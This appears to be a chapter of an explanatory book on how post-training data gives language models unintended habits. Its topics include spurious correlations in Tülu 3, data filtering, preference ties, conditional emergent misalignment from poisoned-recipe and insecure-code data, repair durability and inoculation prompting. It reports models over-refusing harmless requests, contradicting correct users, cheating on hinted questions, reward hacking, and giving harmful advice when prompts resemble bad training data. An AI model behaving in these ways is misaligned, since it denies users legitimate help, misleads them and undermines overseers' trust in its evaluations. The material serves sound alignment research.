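OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Anyone could read the instruction because OpenAI had published Codex's prompt along with its code, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports. OpenAI also supplied a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creature references back.

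Such an instruction suppresses the habit in one product but does not change the model's weights. Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction. In a message quoted in the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena confirmed the creature habit from its own traffic. This is outside evidence that the habit existed in the model itself, though it does not show what caused it.

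Zhao and colleagues tested a way to keep the behaviour from spreading to other prompts. While training Qwen to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalised changes to the answers it gave without a system prompt. The share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the share under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%. A developer could use this method without knowing goblins were the problem, if the trained behaviour was meant for one prompt only. It would be less suitable for training meant to improve the model under every prompt.

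### A trait that is easy to count

OpenAI could trace this habit through its data by searching for the word "goblin", but an outsider could easily miss it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of attempts to make GPT models mention goblins in single replies. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the habit, but OpenAI later attributed it to a reward.

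The test asked about creatures, so it was the wrong way to detect a habit of using goblins as metaphors. It was also too small to detect a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten answers will contain no goblins about 90% of the time.

Searching for a single word won't find the answers in which a model agrees with a mistaken customer, so someone has to judge each answer. OpenAI's success in tracing the goblins to their source is therefore weak evidence that it could do the same for a subtler trait. People noticed the goblins because they were so odd, so the case doesn't show how often a reward for one personality affects the others. Other habits may also have spread. The reward was meant to encourage a whole manner of speaking, and other parts of that manner could have reached ordinary answers without anyone counting them.

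## The Tülu 3 training data: unnoticed correlations in curated datasets

OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward that favoured them. A model can also pick up equally odd habits from supervised fine-tuning on curated examples, even when each example looks fine by itself. In February 2026, Murray and colleagues reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13."

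The model could evidently add, so the researchers looked at the wording. They tried dozens of versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku answered no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers could not find a rule for which wordings caused the mistake.

### How separate datasets combine

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many datasets, each made to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting false claims. Each dataset also has its own formats and phrasing. Murray and colleagues call these datasets chunks, and they use the term "chunky post-training" when a model learns to react to a chunk's typical format or phrasing and so shows that chunk's behaviour in the wrong situations.

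Suppose a dataset of false claims consists mostly of short questions starting with "Is" or "Did". The form of the question then predicts a correction about as well as the falsehood does, and the model can lower its loss by using either. This is the same underspecification as in the two-feature example, but it is harder to see by checking the data because every answer is right. The dataset lacks short questions about true claims, which nobody wrote because models hardly seem to need training to confirm that 5+8=13.

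Murray and colleagues did not trace Haiku's answers to its training data, so this is only a plausible explanation. They used the Tülu 3 family of models to trace failures. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built these models from Meta's Llama 3.1, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and released them with the training data and code.

### Searching for failures

To find such failures before users do, the researchers wrote a search program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). A developer gives it a description of a kind of failure, for example contradicting a user who is right, and it looks for prompts that cause it. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Each round has four steps:

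1. The program draws up to five attributes from a long list of short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". The list came from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.
2. A language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. The program typically collects 360 prompts this way.
3. The model under test answers each prompt, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 mean an unambiguous failure.
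4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute gets a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it, and the next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

For example, if the attribute "asks a yes-or-no question" belongs to two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, and "mentions chemistry" belongs only to the second, their weights are 170 and 80. The next round draws the yes-or-no attribute about twice as often. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches tend to find different kinds of prompts, so the researchers typically ran 15 at once.

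The table gives some of their results. Each figure is the percentage of prompts that made the model fail in the way described, out of 75 taken from the end of the search.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Ignoring needs such as distress | Needless code | Needless maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
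| Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |

These figures are shares of prompts found by a program that searched for failures, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100 for GPT-5.1 means that the search could fill its whole list with harmless requests that the model refused, not that the model refuses every harmless request. A low figure is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed failures. Tülu 3 has the highest figure in four of the five columns shown, but the search also used attributes taken from Tülu 3's training data, which may have made that model's failures easier to find.

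To check whether the failures depended on exact wording, the researchers rewrote the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Apart from the maths category, the models generally still failed in tens of percent of cases. However, the tests used single questions without a system prompt. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

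### Tracing failures to training examples

Murray and colleagues' second program, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts from one bad answer and looks for the training examples that led to it. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each prompt in the training data and ten of each answer. The program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, and then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups.

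One judge model writes ten descriptions of a bad answer without being told what is wrong with it. A second judge, which is told, picks the three descriptions that best explain the failure. For each of these, the program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts how many of those answers' prompts fall into each group. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

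In one case, Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. TURF linked this to training prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which had 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. The developers presumably wanted coding examples and didn't think about how formally the prompts were written.

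A very small dataset can have a similar effect. Tülu 3 learned who made it from 220 prompts among about 940,000, and it then sometimes claimed that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. The developers had included examples where the right answer was Ai2, but apparently too few where it was someone else. The model also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search found several training examples that refused to give technical details of that phone, so the model had learned to refuse questions about the phone from examples meant to teach it about confidential information.

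TURF does not adjust its hit counts for how common a group is. If half of all training prompts mentioned programming, about 500 of any 1,000 unrelated examples would too. A high count is therefore only a lead, and confirming it requires retraining on changed data.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Correlations like these can also lower a model's scores on standard tests. One maths dataset made up 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appeared in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. 65% of its answers used sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it writes sympy code it may invent the output.

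When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell. This tendency to use sympy more with LaTeX had persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers.

In another test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just one word, and its performance dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model trained on different data, hardly changed, so the new format had not made the questions much harder in themselves.

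The researchers also tracked several of these habits through the later stages of Tülu 3's training. The habits sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened, but they generally persisted, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes. The habits were present in the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, which were all fine-tuned on the same examples.

### Removing examples and adding counterexamples

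The clearest causal evidence concerns why Tülu 3 rejected certain true claims. Its training data included coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model question false premises and be less sycophantic. About 250 prompts asked about inventions. One, for example, asked when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the assistant replied that he hadn't. After training, the model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

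Murray and colleagues varied the number of these false-invention questions in the training data, and added varying numbers of questions in the same form about true inventions, with normal answers. Removing false-invention questions made the models reject true claims less often, and so did adding true-invention questions. Leaving out the rest of coconot also lowered the rate, so examples in other formats had contributed to these rejections.

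Every version still rejected over 90% of false claims, so the desired trait survived, though this may have been easy to achieve. If the rate stayed that high with or without the rest of coconot, other training probably taught the model to reject false claims about inventions.

Even a few counterexamples can matter. A model that uses only the form of the question, and rejects every invention claim with the same probability, can reach zero loss on 250 false claims by always rejecting. If 25 true claims are added, its lowest possible average loss is 0.30 per question, which it reaches by rejecting 250/275, or 91%, of the time. With 250 true claims, the lowest loss is 0.69. A model that checks the facts can bring its loss close to zero in all three cases, so once there are counterexamples, checking gives a lower loss than relying on form. Training still might not produce a model that checks,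 since the model could also lower its loss by memorising the added examples.

The researchers ran a similar test on Tülu 3's tendency to end maths solutions with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples followed this pattern, and 93% of answers to two-part questions included the phrase. Models trained without examples of the phrase never used it. When the researchers kept some examples with the phrase and added more without it, the models used it less. They seemed to learn roughly how often the phrase should appear.

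### When filtering fails

Rosser and Lee report in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that finding and deleting the examples responsible for a behaviour often fails to remove it. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, another open Ai2 model, on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the training examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

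For most habits, removing the selected examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting all bold markup from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text, but this result is surprising and needs replication.

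The ranking methods did work when the researchers deliberately added the data that caused the problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A judge model then selected 6,000 examples for removal, including 97% of the risky ones, and after retraining the rate fell to zero. Removing half the data at random only reduced it to 13.9%.

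OLMo 3's earlier training had included material from Tülu 3. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model already had most of the habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. In support of this, fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the habits. Refusal was the exception, as it did not increase after training on coding problems. It fell when they filtered the data and came back when they added the refusal examples to the coding data. Filtering worked somewhat better for the two habits they tested when they started from a version of OLMo 3 without the intermediate training on maths, code and instructions.

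This may explain why the phrase "I hope it is correct" was easy to remove and bold text was not. The phrase came from the fine-tuning data, and a model that never saw it there never used it. AI assistants often use bold text, so a model may already associate it with being an assistant. Filtering can prevent a model from learning something new from a dataset, but it is much less effective against a habit that the remaining examples also bring out. OpenAI's filtering of creature words faces the same difficulty if the base model already links goblins with a playful style.

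Finding and removing the training examples behind a behaviour has also worked when nobody planted them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how OLMo 2 7B learned from preference data to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to identify the examples responsible. Removing those examples before retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. Like Rosser and Lee's exception, this case concerns refusal.

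### Ties in preference data

Preference data need a different kind of counterexample. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. If the better answers also tend to be longer, the model may learn to prefer length. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add "ties", which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature.

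In one experiment, the model recommends hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine which hotel is better, but in the training data the better hotel usually also has a newer building, a larger lobby and more staff. To make a tie, the researchers copy a hotel's profile and replace the irrelevant details with another hotel's. They then mark one of the two versions as better at random.

Let *m* be the margin, a measure of how much more the trained model favours the first answer over the second than the original model did. DPO's loss is −log σ(*m*) when the first answer is the better one, where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). A tie's average loss over both outcomes of the coin toss is

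−½ log σ(*m*) − ½ log σ(−*m*)

This is smallest at *m* = 0, where the model has no preference. Its slope is ½ tanh(*m*/2), which is 0.05 for a margin of 0.2, 0.38 for a margin of 2, and never more than 0.5. A tie therefore produces no gradient when the model is already indifferent, and a strong gradient against the unwanted preference when the margin is large.

Moya and colleagues use this to choose ties. They train a model on the ordinary pairs, calculate its margin on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. Then they train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties. A large margin also suggests that a tie varies the details the model relies on most. They prove that a tie's expected benefit increases with the size of its margin, for a simplified model and assuming normally distributed differences between the answers.

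They measured clean accuracy, the accuracy on test pairs where the irrelevant feature is unrelated to quality. They also tested pairs with the correlation reversed, but a model that had learned to prefer old buildings would do well on those for the wrong reason.

| Experiment | 500 random ties | 500 chosen ties | Larger random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, artificial data | 71.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% with 1,500 |
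| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 85.7% | 92.9% | 92.5% with 1,000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 77.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% with 750 |

In the first experiment, 500 chosen ties produced as much gain as 1,500 random ones because many of the random ties had small margins and changed little. That network has only about 19,000 weights and takes lists of numbers as input, and the whole gain is under three percentage points. The gain was larger in the hotel task, where clean accuracy without any ties was 73.4%. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis. Adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected even if the model judges safety as well as before, because it no longer uses the number of emojis, which helps identify the safer answer in those data.

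The ties worked much less well when the researchers added them to a model that had already learned the unwanted preference. Training that model further with all 2,000 hotel ties raised its clean accuracy to 86.9%, but also raised its mean squared margin on new ties from 27.4 to 32.8. A model trained with the ties from the start reached 95.8% clean accuracy and a mean squared margin of 0.48. Better accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has stopped using the irrelevant feature.

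### Correlations that nobody has found

To make a tie, a developer must know which feature is irrelevant and be able to change it without changing the answer's quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make useful ties when the feature is unknown. One existing method, RRM, avoids the problem by labelling two answers written for other requests as a tie for the current one. But such answers usually differ in relevant ways too, so training on them may also weaken preferences the developer wants to keep.

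SURF needs less information, because it can identify that formal language leads to needless code even if nobody suspected a link. It still needs a description of the failure, so somebody must already have thought needless code might be a problem. Ai2 (2026) warns that preference training can strengthen "a behavior no one thought to test for". Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* predicts before training which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken. The company reports an *R*² of 0.9, meaning the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the model learned. This could give developers an early warning, but the figure can only cover behaviours that somebody measured.

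Even a known correlation can be hard to break. If the garden centre's employee never contradicted a customer, none of her letters show how she would have done it, and deleting the worst cases of agreement would not change that. The owner would have to write corrections himself, in her style and with the Latin names, on enough subjects that the model does not learn to disagree only about pruning. If he did not know about the agreeableness, he could at most add other kinds of good examples and hope that they dilute whatever is wrong with the letters.

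## Poisoned fish recipes: diluting bad data with good data

The owner of the garden centre might mix the employee's letters with thousands of ordinary conversations in which an assistant politely corrects people's mistakes. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that mixing good data into bad data reduces emergent misalignment, and that a little further training on good data can realign a misaligned model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tried both remedies in *Conditional misalignment* and found that much of the misalignment came back when prompts resembled the bad data.

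Their first dataset consisted of recipes, which were normal except that every dish with fish or other seafood had a poisonous ingredient. One recipe for baked cod, for example, includes a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

The models were tested on the eight questions from the original insecure-code study and on a maritime version of each. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about a seafood dinner party. None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the model had learned to do more than poison fish dishes.

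This is conditional misalignment, meaning the misalignment appears only when the prompt shares features with the training data or the training prompt. In the Hitler experiment, Betley and colleagues deliberately used distinctive formatting as the condition, but here the condition is a subject that any user might mention.

The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but its detailed results show some from GPT-4.1 even when 10% of the recipes were poisoned. These became more common as the share of poisoned recipes rose.

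### Insecure code among helpful conversations

The good and bad recipes looked alike apart from the fish, but in a second experiment the two kinds of data differed in almost every respect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure-code examples with ordinary requests for help, answered by GPT-4.1. They then asked the model the eight questions twice, once unchanged and once with a system prompt telling it to write every answer as a string in a Python template.

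Without the system prompt, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Under the coding prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% and 43.3% when it made up 90%. For GPT-4o, replacing most of the insecure code with helpful conversations therefore lowered misalignment under this prompt by less than three percentage points. A developer who tested the models only without the system prompt would miss this and conclude that one good example in ten is enough.

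Some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even with 5% insecure code. Other reminders of code also brought out misalignment, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, although code templates usually had a stronger effect. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, and when bad security advice replaced the insecure code. With the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which many harmless users might make.

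On one question, in which a user offered to grant the model one wish, the rate of misaligned answers fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers repeated the training six times at three of the shares and concluded that the drop was not noise, so simple dilution cannot explain it.

### Why the model learns a condition

Dilution would work as hoped if the model could not tell the two kinds of data apart. If 20% of the examples showed the undesired trait and nothing in the requests distinguished them from the rest, the model would learn to show the trait about 20% of the time, much as Tülu 3 learned roughly how often to write "I hope it is correct".

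But the model can fit both kinds of data, because a request for Python code looks nothing like a request for marriage advice. Suppose the strength of the trait is *f* = *b* + *cz*, where *z* is 1 for a coding prompt and 0 for any other. Then *b* affects every answer, while *c* affects only those to coding prompts. Insecure code has *z* = 1 and a target of 1, and helpful conversations have *z* = 0 and a target of 0. Only *b* = 0 and *c* = 1 fit both exactly, whatever the proportions of the mixture. Without any helpful conversations, every pair with *b* + *c* = 1 fits, and training from zero gives each weight 0.5.

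Training usually stops before the fit is exact. The table shows the trait's strength after 100 steps with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The second column is for a model with only the weight *b*, so it cannot tell the data apart.

| Share of bad examples | Cannot tell them apart | Can tell them apart, ordinary prompt | Can tell them apart, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
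| 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Reducing the bad examples from 90% to 20% removes most of the trait from ordinary prompts but only about a seventh of it from coding prompts. With more training, the trait would disappear from ordinary prompts and reach full strength on coding prompts in every mixture. GPT-4o separated the two kinds of prompt even better than this model does, since it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after training on 90% insecure code. Code and conversation are probably easier to separate than prompts that differ in a single feature, because they differ in many ways.

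To lower *c*, the developer needs good answers to coding prompts, but the helpful conversations contained few if any. More conversations of the same kind would not lower *c*, because they have *z* = 0 and so produce no gradient for it.

Dubiński and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that dilution mainly removes the general change. The linear model explains when the trait appears but not why it is so broad. Under the coding prompt, the models wrote insecure code, but they also gave harmful advice and expressed extreme views on other subjects. One explanation is that the models learn a whole persona and when to adopt it.

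### Repair by later training

A developer may discover a fault only after training, when it is too late to change the mixture. Dubiński and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. More conversations led to less misalignment, both with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

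The tenfold difference comes from very few answers. Each of the three training runs was tested with 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the prompt. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the remaining effect is small.

In these experiments, training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked far better than mixing. The models trained this way saw 6,000 insecure examples and 10,000 helpful ones, so insecure code made up 37.5% of their data. Yet their misalignment rate under the coding prompt was about a fiftieth of the rate for GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture. One likely reason is that insecure code appears throughout training on a mixture, so the updates keep strengthening the behaviour on coding prompts, whereas this stops once the developer switches to helpful conversations.

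The linear model predicts a weaker repair than the one seen in GPT-4o. After training on insecure code alone, *b* and *c* are both 0.5. Helpful conversations then bring *b* to zero but leave *c* unchanged, so the trait keeps half its strength on coding prompts however long the training lasts. In GPT-4o the trait nearly disappeared, presumably because conversation and code use many of the same weights. This overlap spread the misalignment in the first place, and it seems to have helped spread the repair too.

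The result also held for other models and other sets of conversations. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding prompt even after about 43,000 helpful examples. More remained in the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where models had learned to hack coding tests. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models worked as agents.

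A developer who knows which examples were bad can write test prompts that resemble them. Otherwise, the cue is hard to guess. A broader set of tests or an automated search, such as Murray and colleagues' SURF, may help, but neither is certain to find the cue.

### How easily the trait returns

Further training can also bring back a fault that had been removed from a model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, gave models one of two faults, removed it by various methods and then continued training.

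The first fault was cheating on multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E, the model followed it to a wrong answer. To repair this, the researchers used 1,000 questions with similar hints, paired with sound reasoning and correct answers. The second fault was the broad misalignment caused by insecure code. It had no obvious cue to target, so they used 500 general questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

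They compared three standard methods with one of their own, giving each a similar number of prompts and updates. Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on the good answers. Reinforcement learning uses GRPO, with a reward for correct or well-behaved answers. Unlearning reverses the usual update on bad examples to raise their loss, while ordinary updates on other examples preserve the model's abilities.

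Their own method, PEARL, is a form of GRPO that also trains the model to recover from a bad start. The researchers collect bad answers from the faulty model, cut each one off at a random point, and have the model under repair continue from there, rewarding only the continuation. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely trains this skill, because a partly repaired model seldom starts an answer badly. Earlier work had found that safety training often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply, so a model that starts badly may carry on misbehaving.

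The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Cheating is the share of questions where the model answers correctly without a hint but switches to the wrong answer when a hint suggests it. For the two misalignment columns, reinforcement learning and PEARL began with a short round of imitation.

| Method | Cheating after repair | After 2,000 more cheating examples | Misalignment after repair | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
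|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Unlearning | 44.7% | not stated | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Before repair, the cheating rate was 70.3% and the misalignment rate 29.5%. Imitation and reinforcement learning removed the cheating about equally well, and it returned to about the same level after both, but reinforcement learning protected against misalignment for longer. PEARL did best on both faults, but it generated up to three times as many answers as ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of answers, misalignment after 18,000 insecure-code examples was 0.12% with PEARL and 1.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the extra answers do not explain the whole advantage.

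The methods were less dependable on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Unlearning reduced cheating to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning left cheating at 74.8% and reduced accuracy on questions without hints to 25.1%, probably because the model learns nothing from GRPO when every answer to a question cheats. Starting with imitation solved this problem and reduced cheating to 1.3%, though accuracy without hints was 40.8%, compared with 47.4% for imitation alone. Imitation also withstood 2,000 new cheating examples better than PEARL did on this model, which He and colleagues attribute to repair data that directly target the hints.

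Even harmless training can weaken a repair. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% when the repair had used imitation, and from 2.0% to 4.1% when it had used PEARL. The broad misalignment did not return.

The original GPT-OSS-20B, which had not previously been misaligned, reached 26.5% after the same 18,000 insecure-code examples, more than any of the repaired models. The repairs therefore made the model harder to misalign than it originally was. If the repaired models still had hidden misalignment, we would expect it to return faster than the original model learned it, so the table is not evidence that the misalignment had been hiding.

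These misalignment rates come from ordinary questions, on which the diluted GPT-4o also looked almost perfect. He et al. describe the second fault as having no identifiable trigger, but the results of Dubiński et al. suggest that a code-like prompt would trigger it. We therefore can't tell from a low rate on ordinary questions whether PEARL removed the condition.

### Repairing faults in released models

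Developers also want to remove faults that nobody planted. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to remove ten faults that released models already had, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about half an hour, and looked at the scores before trying again. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

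Anthropic, where part of the team worked, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Most of their methods changed the answers the model learned to give, and 74% of the 1,601 methods used the model's own outputs. For sycophancy, nearly all trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, combined safety examples with edits to the activation direction that controls refusal.

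The best method against deception included some training prompts with a false statement for the model to correct, and others with the same wording around a true statement for it to confirm. The true statements guard against the model learning the wrong condition for making a correction, as do the true-invention questions that Murray and colleagues added to Tülu 3's data.

The fixes lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the method against reward hacking also lowered the score on a maths test by 10 points. Anthropic's summary is too generous in saying that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The capability check rejected a method only if the drop was statistically clear, and with so few test questions a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not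 show that capabilities are unchanged.

They tested the repairs on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in automated Petri audits, and the improvements mostly carried over. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, however, the result did not generalise, so a repair can also be conditional. These tests can reveal a repair that works only in a familiar format. The researchers did not check whether a cue from the training data brings the fault back, and it is unclear what such a cue would be, since the faults did not come from a known set of bad examples. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

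In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested, which guards against a model that behaves well only in tests. The winning method used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the 65% score came from the same kind of audit Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on.

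## Spanish and capital letters: asking for the unwanted trait during training

Diluting or repairing bad data takes good examples, and the owner of the garden centre may have none. Inoculation prompting lets him train on the flawed letters unchanged. He adds an instruction such as "Agree with whatever the customer says" to every training prompt, and leaves it out when customers use the assistant. He hopes the model will learn to agree only when told to, and to use the Latin names as a general habit.

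Two groups developed the method independently and published it in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on a harmless pair of traits. They had GPT-4o rewrite worked solutions to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and used a judge model to check that the answers were still right. After fine-tuning on these solutions, GPT-4.1 showed both traits in ordinary conversation too.

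The researchers put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 again. On 100 unrelated chat requests without that prompt, the new model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompt instead asked for capitals, the resulting model wrote in Spanish with hardly any capitals. Training separated the two traits even though no example had shown one without the other.

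Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its capitalisation, and the researchers could not explain why. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how often its answers showed exactly one of the two traits. The table compares the results under two test prompts, "You are a helpful assistant" and the same sentence followed by "Be concise".

| System prompt in training | Capitalised English, plain test prompt | Uncapitalised Spanish, plain test prompt | Capitalised English, "Be concise" | Uncapitalised Spanish, "Be concise" |
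|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The first row is low because that model usually showed both traits at once. Inoculation against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculation against Spanish gave the intended result in 35% or 75% of answers, depending on two words in the test prompt, so a single test prompt is a poor way to judge how well the method works.

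### Insecure code and unpopular tastes

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, and on a new dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in each case, and also worked on GPT-4.1-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

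The inoculated models still wrote insecure code or expressed odd tastes when tested without the prompt. These habits partly carried over to new material. The insecure-code model also wrote flawed programs for two other sets of coding problems, though to a lesser degree. The model trained on tastes in subjects such as art, music and architecture chose unpopular options more often in a test that also covered films, food and travel. In the Spanish experiment, the desired trait had to spread further, from maths problems to ordinary chat.

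The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. For insecure code, a prompt saying that the assistant's programs often contain subtle errors worked about as well as the one about malice, but a nearly identical prompt that did not mention errors gave no protection. "You are evil" was much less effective than either prompt containing the word "malicious", a difference that would be hard to guess from the meaning of the words.

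### Less error to learn from

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the undesired trait less surprising. If the model already assigns high probability to Spanish answers, they cause little loss, so there is little pressure to change its general behaviour.

If a model shows a trait with probability *p* and the loss is −log *p*, training pushes towards the trait in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original model would answer a maths problem in Spanish 1% of the time and in capitals 1% of the time, so that 1 − *p* is 0.99 for both traits. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 95%, 1 − *p* for Spanish falls to 0.05, and training at first pushes about twenty times as hard towards capitals as towards Spanish.

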